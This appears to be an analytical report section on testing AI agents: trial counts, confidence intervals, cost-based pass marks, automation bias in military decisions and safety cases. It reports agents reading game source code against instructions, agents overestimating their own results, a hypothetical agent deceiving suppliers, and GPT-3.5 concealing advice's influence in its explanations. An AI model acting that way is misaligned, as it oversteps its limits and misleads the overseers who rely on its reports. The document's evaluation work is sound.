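Stronger agents are also worse at checking their finished work than at the rest of the job. Huang and Xiao watched an agent lose five newly built settlers in one Freeciv session. It blamed enemy attacks and twice built escorts, which didn't help. It then found a log line showing that the settlers were disbanding for lack of food, changed the rule for building them and confirmed the fix. The agent diagnosed this problem carefully, but its finished program won two games out of 16.

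The agents consistently did little final checking. In 65 of the 91 dungeon-game sessions that the agent ended itself, its last test of the program used only starting positions it had already tried. When agents predicted how well their programs would do, they overestimated in 18 of 21 cases. Huang and Xiao then replaced the practice positions with fresh ones midway through some sessions. The success rate of the finished programs rose by an average of 12.4 points, and it rose in all nine pairs that ran to completion, out of twelve started. This outside change partly corrected a habit that had lasted through several generations of models.

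### How much of the score belongs to the harness

A change of harness can also make an unchanged model look much more capable. In *SAGA*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a harness for Freeciv without retraining the model. A typical harness for this game gives the model the coordinates of every soldier and city. To see that a city is in danger, the model has to calculate how far each soldier is from it, and language models do this arithmetic unreliably. Jin and colleagues argue that this is why agents miss approaching armies.

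SAGA does the arithmetic in ordinary code and gives the model short sentences describing what is near each unit and in which direction. It raises an alert when an enemy unit moves well away from its own cities, which often means an attack is coming. The model that plans the turn writes separate orders for cities, garrisons, civilians, armies and government, so an emergency can change the military orders without stopping work on granaries. Every six turns, or at once if enemy soldiers appear within four tiles of a city, SAGA also calls the model to compare progress with the current goals and set new ones. These reviews resemble the scheduled checks and lists of open commitments that Andrews and colleagues suggested but did not test.

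SAGA had a higher average final score than the five other harnesses in the comparison, and it used 27 per cent fewer output tokens (the units of text a model writes) than the best of them. Its only significant lead over all five was in developing cities, which the others cut back first when they overspent on soldiers. When it carried lessons over from game to game, it did better in its fifth game than in its first on four different maps.

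These results support the view that missed threats and excessive armies are partly faults of the harness, so an old score may understate the model's ability. They are not conclusive, because a final score in this kind of game can reward the wrong choices, as Liu and colleagues found with their scoreboard traps. The instructions for each role also contain strategic advice from human experts, and Jin and colleagues say that a model can't reliably set goals or reflect on a game without it. Some of SAGA's score is therefore due to that advice, and a company that licensed the same model but wrote its own instructions would get an agent that plays differently.

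Test conditions can mislead in either direction even when the harness stays the same:

- Huang and Xiao also had models write the dungeon program in one attempt, without playing the game. The best of them averaged at most 27 per cent. Letting agents experiment added between 10 and 78 points, so a test that forbids trial runs can badly underrate an agent that would have them at work.
- *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared task environments prepared by experts with everything an employee in the role could see. The agents met 76.7 per cent of the criteria in the prepared version and 68.0 per cent in the fuller one. A tidy test folder flatters the agent.

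### Better reasoning, and better execution of bad plans

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better as they reason better. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested 22 models in strategic games and found that longer chains of reasoning did not consistently improve decisions. Giving a model a demographic identity to play also changed how well it reasoned, even though the identity was irrelevant to the problem. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the result concerns the quality of play more than ethics.

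Newer models broke fewer of their operators' rules in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, but GPT-5.2 cooperated less than the much older GPT-4o in GT-HarmBench. Skill can also lead to a worse result. In Chupilkin's game, agents knew which round was last, reasoned correctly backward from it, and attacked immediately.

Agents that are good enough to do research on a game can also find shortcuts. In 30 of 292 dungeon-game trials, the agent read the game's source code although its instructions discouraged this. Huang and Xiao found no sign that reading the code helped on the final exam. An employer would still want to know about this behavior, because an agent at work might open payroll files against instructions.

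More capability can turn a harmless tendency into a harmful one. An agent that carries out only half of its plans also carries out only half of its bad plans. Roughly, the chance of harm in a job is

chance that the agent chooses a harmful plan × chance that it succeeds in carrying the plan out.

A more capable agent can do more harm even if it attempts deception less often. Suppose a purchasing agent tries to mislead the supplier in 4 per cent of its deals but fails three times out of four, so it does harm in 1 per cent of deals. Its replacement tries in only 2 per cent but succeeds nine times in ten, so it does harm in 1.8 per cent. A tester who counted only the first agent's successful deceptions would also have underestimated how often it tried.

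The same risk applies to the Portugal game. A stronger model with sound tools would have bombed Toulouse sooner if it had fixed on the same wrong threat. We couldn't judge from the speed of its bombing whether it would have noticed France's diplomatic lead before bombing the city.

A single score can't separate unfinished work from prohibited actions. An ORGWorld day counts as failed if the agent forgets a duty, or if it completes every duty but takes one prohibited action. Fable 5.2 failed 30.4 per cent of days, and a buyer would see that figure very differently if nearly all the failures were forgotten duties than if a third were forbidden payments. A useful report would give a separate figure for each kind of failure.

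### How long a test result stays good

The Remote Labor Index measures the share of paid projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as the human's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent less than eight months later. The newer models also had a stronger harness, so some of the rise may not come from the models themselves. Either way, an organisation that spent a year considering the first figure would have based its decision on an agent that was no longer the best available.

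Low capability scores go out of date fastest, because newer models usually score higher. A team that rejected an agent because it couldn't do the work should try again with the next model. Changes in tendencies are harder to predict. A new model may be more or less restrained than the last one, and the team can't work out which from its capability scores. Nor can the team assume that a new version will be honest because an earlier version of the same product was.

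An agent also needs new tests when its harness changes, even if the model stays the same. Extra tools give an agent more ways to do its job and more ways to do something forbidden. When the model and the harness both change, testing the old and new versions of each in all four combinations shows which change made the difference.

If the hospital changed the model behind the agent that draws up its night rota, it would have to count the gaps in cover again. It would also have to count, separately, how often the youngest nurses get the worst shifts on nights when several rotas would work. The new model might leave no gaps and still give the youngest nurses the worst shifts more often than the old one did.

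## How many trials, and what pass mark, would justify wider use?

A hospital that recounts the gaps in its rota has to decide how many nights to count. Thirty nights without a gap would not rule out frequent failures, because an agent that leaves a gap on almost one night in ten still has about a 5 per cent chance of such a run. The number of trials needed depends on how rare failure has to be, which depends on how serious a failure would be.

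### What 20 games can settle

In eight of the 20 defeats that Andrews and colleagues recorded in Civilization VI, the agent never checked victory progress near the end. That is 40 per cent, but the rate over thousands of games could be quite different. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that, over many repeated studies, would produce a range containing the true rate 95 per cent of the time. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

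(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. For eight misses in 20, the interval runs from about 22 to 61 per cent. For the agents' three wins in 23 games, it runs from about 5 to 32 per cent. That range includes the one in eight games that an average player would win against seven others, so we can't tell from this record whether the agents were better or worse than average. The intervals allow only for chance, not for differences that another map or another mix of models would make.

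Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many games. Measuring a rate near 40 per cent to within five percentage points either way would take about 370 defeats.

Even 50 games may not be enough to show which of two players is better. Lucca counted one player as better only if the whole interval for its win rate lay above the other's. One of his models won 20 of 50 games against the simple priority list and lost 27. Its interval ran from 28 to 54 per cent, so he declared neither player better. A sample of this size can still reveal a large difference. Two other models lost all 50 games to the same list, which left no doubt that the list was better.

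### Trials without a failure

With serious failures, testers usually hope to see none at all. If an agent fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want that chance to be no more than 5 per cent for an agent that fails at the highest rate they would accept. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

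n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3 ÷ p. About 3,000 trials without a failure are therefore needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than once in a thousand trials.

One game costs $31 to $229 in model fees and takes two to eight hours, according to Andrews and colleagues. Three thousand games would cost about $93,000 to $690,000 and take 250 to 1,000 days if run one at a time. A ministry or a large bank could afford the fees, but it would have to run many games at once to finish before the model went out of date.

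If a test allows no failures, a single failure ends it, and the testers may be tempted to keep running trials until the results look good again. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,700 trials, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. The testers have to choose how many failures to allow before they start. If they plan for 3,000 trials with no failures and extend the test to 4,700 only after seeing one, an agent with a true failure rate of exactly one in a thousand passes about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

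A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails on average once in 3,000 trials, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37 per cent chance of passing. For a 90 per cent chance, it would have to fail only about once in 28,000. A longer test that allows a few failures rejects fewer good agents but costs more to run.

### A pass mark from the stakes

The cost of an error can determine what failure rate is acceptable. Let B be what the organisation gains from each decision before counting errors. The agent makes an error with probability p, someone catches a share c of those errors in time, and each uncaught error costs L. The average result per decision is B − p(1 − c)L, which is positive as long as p is below

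p* = B ÷ ((1 − c)L)

Suppose an agent reviews supply contracts. Each review saves $500 in lawyers' time, and staff catch 80 per cent of its errors before anyone signs.

| Loss from an uncaught error | Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 25% | 11 |
| $100,000 | 2.5% | 119 |
| $1 million | 1 in 400 | about 1,200 |
| $10 million | 1 in 4,000 | about 12,000 |

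An agent with 200 clean trials would qualify for the contracts in the first two rows but not for the others. The organisation can set a different requirement for each kind of contract, so it doesn't need to approve or reject the agent for all of them at once.

At this pass mark, the organisation only breaks even. An agent that fails on a quarter of the $10,000 contracts, for example, adds nothing on average. To keep at least half of the $500, the organisation would have to halve the acceptable failure rate, and testing for the lower rate takes about twice as many trials when the rate is low. A firm that could not survive a $10 million loss should set a still lower rate, because the break-even calculation uses average losses and doesn't account for the risk of bankruptcy.

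The share of errors that staff catch, c, is also an estimate. A manager could measure it by planting 20 errors in contracts and counting how many the staff find. If they find 16, the interval for c runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. If c is 58 per cent, the acceptable rate for a $10 million loss falls to about one in 8,300, and the test needs about 25,000 clean trials instead of 12,000.

### Comparing the agent with people

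The calculation so far compares the agent with leaving the work undone. Usually people already do the work, and they make mistakes too. Suppose they make errors at rate h and colleagues catch a share k of them. If B now stands for what the agent saves compared with a person, the pass mark becomes

p* = h(1 − k) ÷ (1 − c) + B ÷ ((1 − c)L)

Suppose lawyers miss a $10 million problem in one contract in a thousand, and colleagues catch 80 per cent of those errors. If colleagues also catch 80 per cent of the agent's errors, the acceptable error rate for the agent rises from one in 4,000 to one in 800, and the test needs about 2,400 trials without an error. But colleagues might catch a smaller share of the agent's errors, for example because those errors are less familiar. If they catch 90 per cent of the lawyers' errors and only 80 per cent of the agent's, the acceptable rate is about one in 1,300,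 and the test needs about 4,000 trials without an error.

A human baseline can make the standard too lenient when people do the work badly. In the first version of this example, the lawyers' uncaught errors cost an average of $2,000 per contract. If the firm doesn't have to sign the contracts, it should check whether using either the lawyers or the agent is better than not signing. If the work has to be done, as in a hospital, beating the current staff is a much more sensible standard.

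Testers should measure the human error rate as carefully as the agent's. They should give staff the same cases, information and time as the agent, and record human errors that would normally go unreported. Otherwise the agent may look worse only because its log records every mistake.

### Proving that self-driving cars are safe

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

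It takes much longer to show that a car is somewhat better than people. If r is the human failure rate and s is the machine's, the distance needed is

n = s × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (r − s))²

The first constant sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and the second gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. Testing a car with 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers would then take about 11 billion miles of driving, or five centuries for the same fleet. A 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

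The same formula works for office decisions. If people make an error in one decision in a thousand and an agent makes 20 per cent fewer, showing the difference takes about 124,000 decisions. Even this assumes the human error rate is known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock point out that drivers fail to report many crashes, and that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. If staff also improve, an agent that only just matched them when testing began could be worse than them by the end.

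They concluded that nobody could prove safety by test-driving before release. They recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules designed to change as evidence arrived.

Ten years later, robotaxis have supplied much of the missing evidence. Waymo, which runs taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. A difference that large is much easier to detect than one of 20 per cent.

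Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that operators must file with the US road-safety regulator. It also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. An independent study of about 50 million miles found a smaller reduction in crashes, of 68 per cent (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study*, 2026).

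Waymo's experience supports Kalra and Paddock's main point, because the evidence came from cars already operating on public roads. It also suggests measuring less serious failures, which happen more often. Showing that self-driving cars match the human death rate takes 275 million miles without a death, but the equivalent for reported injuries is only 3.9 million miles. A firm testing a contract agent could count wrong dates and prices as well as disastrous clauses. This helps only if agents that make few small errors also make few large ones, which the firm would have to check.

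### Where the calculation breaks down

All these numbers assume independent trials. A tester who runs 30 scenarios 100 times each has 3,000 results, but results from the same scenario tend to be alike. A standard correction from survey statistics is

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is how strongly results within a scenario resemble one another, from 0 to 1. With r at 0.3, the 3,000 runs are worth about 98 independent ones. Without a failure, they show only that the agent fails less than about 3 per cent of the time. Thousands more Civilization VI games on the same two maps would therefore reveal little about other maps.

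The work also has to resemble the test. Suppose the contract agent gets every English contract right, but 5 per cent of the firm's real contracts are in Polish and it gets half of those wrong. Its overall failure rate is 2.5 per cent, a hundred times the limit for the $10 million contracts, and no number of English trials would reveal this. Similarly, trials run before a change of model or harness would not reveal any failures the change introduces.

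A single failure rate is almost meaningless when an agent faces adversaries. If one wording in 4,000 tricks the agent, ordinary customers will rarely use such a wording. An attacker who can try 10,000 wordings has about a 92 per cent chance of finding one that works, and can then use it repeatedly. For an agent that deals with strangers, the time skilled attackers take to break it is a more useful measure.

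Errors can also occur in many copies of a model at once. A company might run 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance of making an error on a given day. If the errors are independent, the company has one about every four days. If every copy shares the same blind spot and meets the same trigger, the company has 1,000 errors on one day about every 11 years. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but staff who can catch four errors in five during an ordinary week would be overwhelmed by 1,000 in a day and would catch a smaller share.

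Finally, nobody can put a defensible dollar figure on some losses, such as a war, but officials can calculate how large a loss per error the evidence would justify risking. With 3,000 clean trials, a $500 gain and 80 per cent of errors caught, the evidence supports using the agent where an error costs up to $2.5 million. Officials know a war would be worse than that, so this evidence wouldn't support using the agent where an error could start one.

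### Are the thresholds for AI too loose?

A pass mark based on costs and benefits is controversial. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI developers are replacing the demanding standards of nuclear and defence engineering with much looser ones, and justifying this by citing an arms race with China and speculative threats to humanity's existence. Khlaaf and Myers West want elected representatives and regulators to decide how much harm is acceptable, with experts advising on the size of the risks.

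The US Department of War's January memorandum calls moving too slowly the greater risk, but that passage gives no acceptable failure rate for testing that judgement.

An older standard comes from Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, and a design target of 10⁻⁸ deaths per person per year. The quoted passage also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is ten times higher, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Both are far too strict for simple trials to verify. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁸ would take about 300 million person-years without a death.

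Nuclear engineers therefore break an accident down into smaller events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of each event and combined the probabilities. This works when engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. The method is much harder to apply to an agent that can do many kinds of work and may fail in ways nobody thought to list.

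Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a good objection to comparing error rates alone, since a thousand copies of an agent are more likely to share a mistake than a thousand lawyers are. I find it less persuasive as a reason to ignore human performance altogether, because if a hospital rejects an agent for being imperfect, its patients still face the errors of tired staff.

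In their account, Starr associated autocratic societies with treating the social cost of an accident as proportional to its expected direct harm. The formula for p* does the same, which is a harder problem for the pass mark. It treats one $10 million loss as equal to a thousand losses of $10,000, although people may care much more about one than the other. It also lets whoever chooses L decide what other people's injuries are worth. A company can reasonably make that choice about its own money, but it has a much weaker claim to make it for the public.

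### The cost of waiting

The usual reply is that delay can also lead to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Kalra built with David Groves. In one scenario, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and are about 90 percent safer by 2035, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, the total is 580,000. In all 500 scenarios, early release saved more lives in the long run.

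That result depends on cars' safety improving faster the more they drive, and on regulators knowing that the first cars are 10 per cent safer. Showing that would take about 51 billion miles by the formula in Kalra's earlier work. The article acknowledges that no accepted method exists for measuring this. Kalra also thought a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and that the best time for release was probably between the two scenarios. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse ran a robotics company and had worked on Google's driverless cars, and says neither he nor the companies influenced the research.

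The argument is strongest where people already do a lot of harm and the machine improves with use. Neither condition is certain to hold for an office agent. Its model does not learn from each contract unless someone retrains it or updates its notes.

For an agent that saves money, the organisation can estimate the cost of delay directly. Suppose the firm handles 100 of the $10 million contracts a day and can decline the work. If the agent never makes an error, each day of waiting costs the firm $50,000. If it fails once in a thousand contracts, the firm loses an average of $150,000 for each day it uses the agent. Waiting another day is therefore better if the chance that the agent has the higher failure rate exceeds 25 per cent. Further testing is worth its cost only if the results could change the decision.

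An alternative to waiting or full release is to give some users access first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how an AI company releases a system useful to both hackers and defenders, and treats delay as harmful. The best policy in the model gives defenders access first. This shows that who gets a system first can matter as much as the release date, though the result concerns releasing AI models rather than deploying agents.

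### Turning benchmark scores into estimates of risk

Trials estimate how often an agent fails, but they rarely show how much harm follows. Researchers have tried to estimate that harm by asking experts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* by asking how much a language model would help a criminal group create and deploy malware inside a large company.

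The experts started from professional forecasters' estimate that such a group would succeed 25 per cent of the time without a model. They then looked at five hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its model could solve. They gave a first estimate alone, discussed it for five minutes and then revised it.

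The estimates rose to 30–35 per cent for the models of the time, and to 40–65 per cent for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. These numbers are rough because the workshop lasted two hours and the results include only five experts' estimates for the harder tasks.

The experts also worked in two groups that disagreed about what the benchmark meant. For the fourth task, the three members of one group gave final estimates of 55 to 60 per cent, while both members of the other gave 33 per cent. The first group thought that a model able to solve such tasks would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the second thought that isolated puzzles were too unlike the messy work of a real attack to reveal much about it. Murray and colleagues note that more puzzles would not settle this disagreement, and they recommend tests that resemble the real activity more closely.

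Such tests now exist. Landolt and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute found Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated network break-in from start to finish. This answers part of the second group's objection, because a break-in takes many connected steps.

Later studies have applied the method to whole attacks. A risk model may contain tens of quantities, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate each one at five levels of AI capability. With 20 quantities and two rounds, each expert makes 200 estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts completed two rounds for one risk model. Their estimates varied much more for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack than for probabilities. The spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates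 were least certain for the most capable systems.

Language models could provide estimates much more cheaply, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines how to evaluate them in this role. In the cyber-risk study, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to people's, but they often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as damage. They also expressed more certainty in their answers, especially at high levels of AI capability. An organisation that used language models to set a pass mark might therefore ask for too few trials.

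There is no agreed method for setting the number of trials or the pass mark. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and much less useful for predicting how often or how badly someone will use it. Most risk models also assume that their quantities are independent, which is rarely justified, even though a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related.

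These studies are about criminals misusing AI, but an organisation could use the same approach to estimate the harm from its own agent's errors. It should keep the experts' disagreement in the calculation instead of averaging their estimates. If their estimates of the loss from a bad contract range from $1 million to $100 million, the contract agent needs from 1,200 to 120,000 clean trials. Finding out why the experts disagree would probably be a better use of the firm's next month than running more tests.

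## Can human approval and gradual rollout cover what tests cannot show?

A firm that would need 120,000 clean contracts before trusting an agent to work alone can still use it sooner. It can have a person approve each action, or it can extend the agent's authority in small steps and watch for errors. Approval helps only if the person catches a good share of the agent's errors, and gradual rollout helps only if errors appear while someone can still correct them.

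### How often people follow bad advice

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch. The officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged the report false and did not alert his superiors. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who want a "human in the loop" have someone like Petrov in mind. Another officer might have believed the report. *Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking and to overlook problems the machine has not flagged.

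Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* tested how people behave in a position like Petrov's. In the experiment, which was for an undergraduate thesis, 113 people went through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

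Two of the three groups also saw risk assessments that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, but that Tao had manipulated. In the first four crises, one group saw reliable assessments, while the other saw one that was absurdly high for a low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

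| Group | Struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 3 of 34 (8.8%) |
| AI that had been reliable | 11 of 35 (31.4%) |
| AI that had failed once | 4 of 44 (9.1%) |

These counts are the ones that match the percentages in Tao's summary and add up to 113. Advice from a reliable system raised the share of strikes by about 23 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 40. So the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

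The participants knew that the assessment used the same 25 indicators they could see, so it gave them no new facts, although it is often sensible to follow an adviser with a good record. Tao did not include a group that received the same advice from a human expert, so some of the effect may be deference to any confident adviser. This matters for explaining why participants followed the advice, but much less for an organisation that relies on the approver to notice a mistake.

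About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, so the rate for trained officers could be quite different. Tao gives reasons it could be higher or lower. Real leaders may take more care and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would be under more stress, face thousands of indicators instead of 25, and perhaps have used the system for years without seeing it fail.

The group that saw a failure struck about as rarely as the group without advice, so showing people a bad failure in training may be an easy remedy. But the advice in the fifth crisis was wrong, so anyone who ignored the AI altogether would have done well. Another crisis with correct and surprising advice would show whether participants had become better judges of the system or had stopped listening to it.

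Replacing the human approver with a second model looks doubtful too. Tao ran the same test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times for each group. Neither model struck in the fifth crisis when it had no advice. With advice from the reliable system, GPT-3.5 struck in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine strikes, GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice and wrote that the indicators looked dangerous, so a reader of its explanation would have missed the advice's influence. Both models are very old, but the result is a reason not to show a checking model another model's conclusions.

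### What an approver needs

An approver needs enough time to disagree. Keating reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, in a barrage that the Maven system enabled. One officer approving them all around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each, less than Tao's participants had. Twenty officers dividing the targets between them would have had almost half an hour for each. An organisation can calculate the time per decision before it deploys an agent, and if that is only a few seconds, it should slow the agent down or hire more approvers.

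Extra time is little use to reviewers whose only facts come from the agent. One of the targets that day was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that outdated data in the system was the likely cause, although Maven's exact role is still in question. An officer who checked the recommendation against the same outdated data would have found that the two matched.

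Keating describes a second case, from a CNN report. US forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst, using AI, had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were in the air before anyone found the mistake. Keating calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias, which is a little strong, because nobody has made public how the analyst used the AI. Whether or not it was automation bias, there were humans in the loop planning the boarding, and the analyst's false report had already shaped their view of the situation.

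The approver also needs the power to refuse. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists organisational pressure, stress and uncertainty among the things that make decisions less reliable when time is short. For example, a pharmacist whose manager counts approvals per hour has a reason to approve. The default matters too, because an agent that acts unless someone objects within a minute will also act when the approver is distracted.

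An approver who confirms everything leaves the error rate unchanged. According to *+972 Magazine*, which Keating cites, Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

As agents improve, approvers find it harder to stay alert because they see fewer errors. If an agent makes one serious error in 1,000 orders and a pharmacist reviews 400 orders a week, the pharmacist will encounter a serious error about once every two and a half weeks. In between, the pharmacist checks hundreds of orders without finding one, and learns to see checking as a waste of time. Managers can plant errors to measure how many the staff catch. Planted errors would also keep staff in practice and show them what the agent's failures look like before a real one does harm.

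Approvers may lose their own skills over time. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop their intuition through practice, and that deferring to AI erodes it. They also worry that if commanders all rely on similar models, fewer people will notice what those models miss. The argument is plausible, though not based on measurement, and it is a reason for approvers to regularly do some of the work without the agent.

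All of this applies even if the agent has little formal authority. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, expects the final say over nuclear force to stay mostly with humans, and therefore wants research on how AI influences the people who have it. Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, similarly argues that AI companies' promises not to build fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from the tools that already help people select and rank targets.

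### Intelligence officers with AI assistants

The CIA has used games to study how people work with such tools. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project between the agency and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. Snow Globe is In-Q-Tel's software for open-ended wargames, where players write their own moves. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) sets out its design, which lets AI, people or both run each stage of a game.

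In April 2025, six people planned a response to an invented geopolitical crisis, each with the help of a GPT-4o assistant. They chose their assistants from six characters. The Pacifist preferred the least aggressive option and the Aggressor the most aggressive one. The Tactician looked at immediate problems and the Strategist at long-term ones. Of the last two, one concentrated on details and the other on the big picture. The players used the assistants to find facts, explain terms, compare courses of action and draft recommendations.

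The players liked the assistants. They rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Every respondent agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". But only four of the six players can have responded, since no other number of respondents up to six gives exactly three-quarters.

The players could also hardly check whether the assistants were accurate. The countries in the scenario had fictional names and little background, so the assistants had to make up plausible details about them. Brennan and colleagues reasonably regard this as an advantage in a game, but it means that "seemed accurate" is a much better measure of the players' trust than of the assistants' accuracy.

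The chat logs are more revealing than the survey. Only one player asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning, and that player had far more experience writing prompts than the others. Brennan and colleagues conclude that better digital skills will probably change how officers use AI. The other five had independent judgement and the power to refuse, but apparently weren't in the habit of asking where an answer came from. An organisation could teach that habit, or have the harness show the sources every time.

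The choice of model may also have narrowed the advice without anyone noticing. In earlier trials, Mistral 7B often leaned towards negotiation even when the character it was playing should have preferred something else. A player who asked several such characters for a range of views might have received much the same advice from each.

Snow Globe would be a good place to test automation bias directly. The organisers could give half the assistants a false report about the other side's forces and compare how the two groups of players respond. League and Dawson similarly argue for including AI systems in wargames, because AI is likely to inform national security decisions and officials need to know how the whole process performs in a crisis. Nobody planted errors in the April game, so the CIA can't use the result to estimate how many its officers would catch.

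### Why a wargame can't prove an agent safe

Using a game to look for faults is very different from using its outcome to choose a policy. Matlin argues that no wargame run with language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a written argument for the system's safety that outsiders can check. Matlin names five ways such games fail. Other studies in this field help to illustrate most of them:

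- Decision laundering: a game makes someone's existing preference look like independent evidence. An official who already favours a blockade could run a game in which a blockade works, then cite the wargame instead of defending the idea.
- Adjudication opacity: nobody can tell why the referee ruled as it did, although, as Epstein found, a change of referee can reverse an outcome.
- Role collapse: players who should differ start to behave alike. Lamparth's simulated pacifists and sociopaths did so, as did some of Snow Globe's characters.
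- Escalation through adjudication: the referee's account makes the crisis worse than the players' moves did. A player might order a routine patrol, for instance, and read in the next update that it has sunk a fishing boat.
- Failure of strategic imagination: the game contains only what the model readily thinks of, as when France invaded Russia in every one of League and Dawson's Napoleonic games.

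In open-ended games, unlike other games, the model's text determines both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. If one copy of a model proposes a blockade and another copy rules that the enemy gave in, the success may show only that the model rates its own plan as convincing.

Failing a test is more informative than passing one. If an adviser recommends a strike because of a false alarm, the test has shown that it can make this mistake, whatever the referee decides about the consequences. A hundred games without such a recommendation cover only the alarms that the designers thought of. This is why Matlin treats wargames as stress tests rather than safety cases.

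The objection doesn't depend on language models being poor strategists. In an earlier review of 100 studies, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) argued that AI was rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and would one day surpass it. They saw this as a reason for more safety research, since officials would be more likely to act on a capable system's advice.

The rule holds AI to a stricter standard than human referees, who also have prejudices and whose wargames have informed policy for decades without safety cases. This seems reasonable because an official can question a human referee, and one referee's habits don't turn up in every game a government runs. A stronger objection than unfairness to AI is that the rule applies equally to a model that referees a nuclear crisis and one that only types up the discussion afterwards. The amount of evidence required should depend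 on what the model does in the game, although a biased summary can also make a bad decision look legitimate.

### A safety case for ordering medicines

Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. A *safety case* starts with a precise claim about one system in one use. "The agent is safe" is too vague, because nothing could count as evidence for it. The safety case then breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each and lists the assumptions. It should also include the best reasons for doubting the conclusion.

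Suppose a hospital wants an agent to reorder routine medicines. The main claim could be that no patient goes without a medicine, or receives the wrong one, because of the agent's orders more often than happens with staff ordering. The case would cover a list of common medicines from approved suppliers, and leave out controlled drugs and anything in short supply nationally. Part of it might look like this, with invented figures:

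| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the right medicines in the right amounts | It reproduces two years of past orders acceptably, then completes 3,000 trial orders without a serious error | Demand unlike anything in those records |
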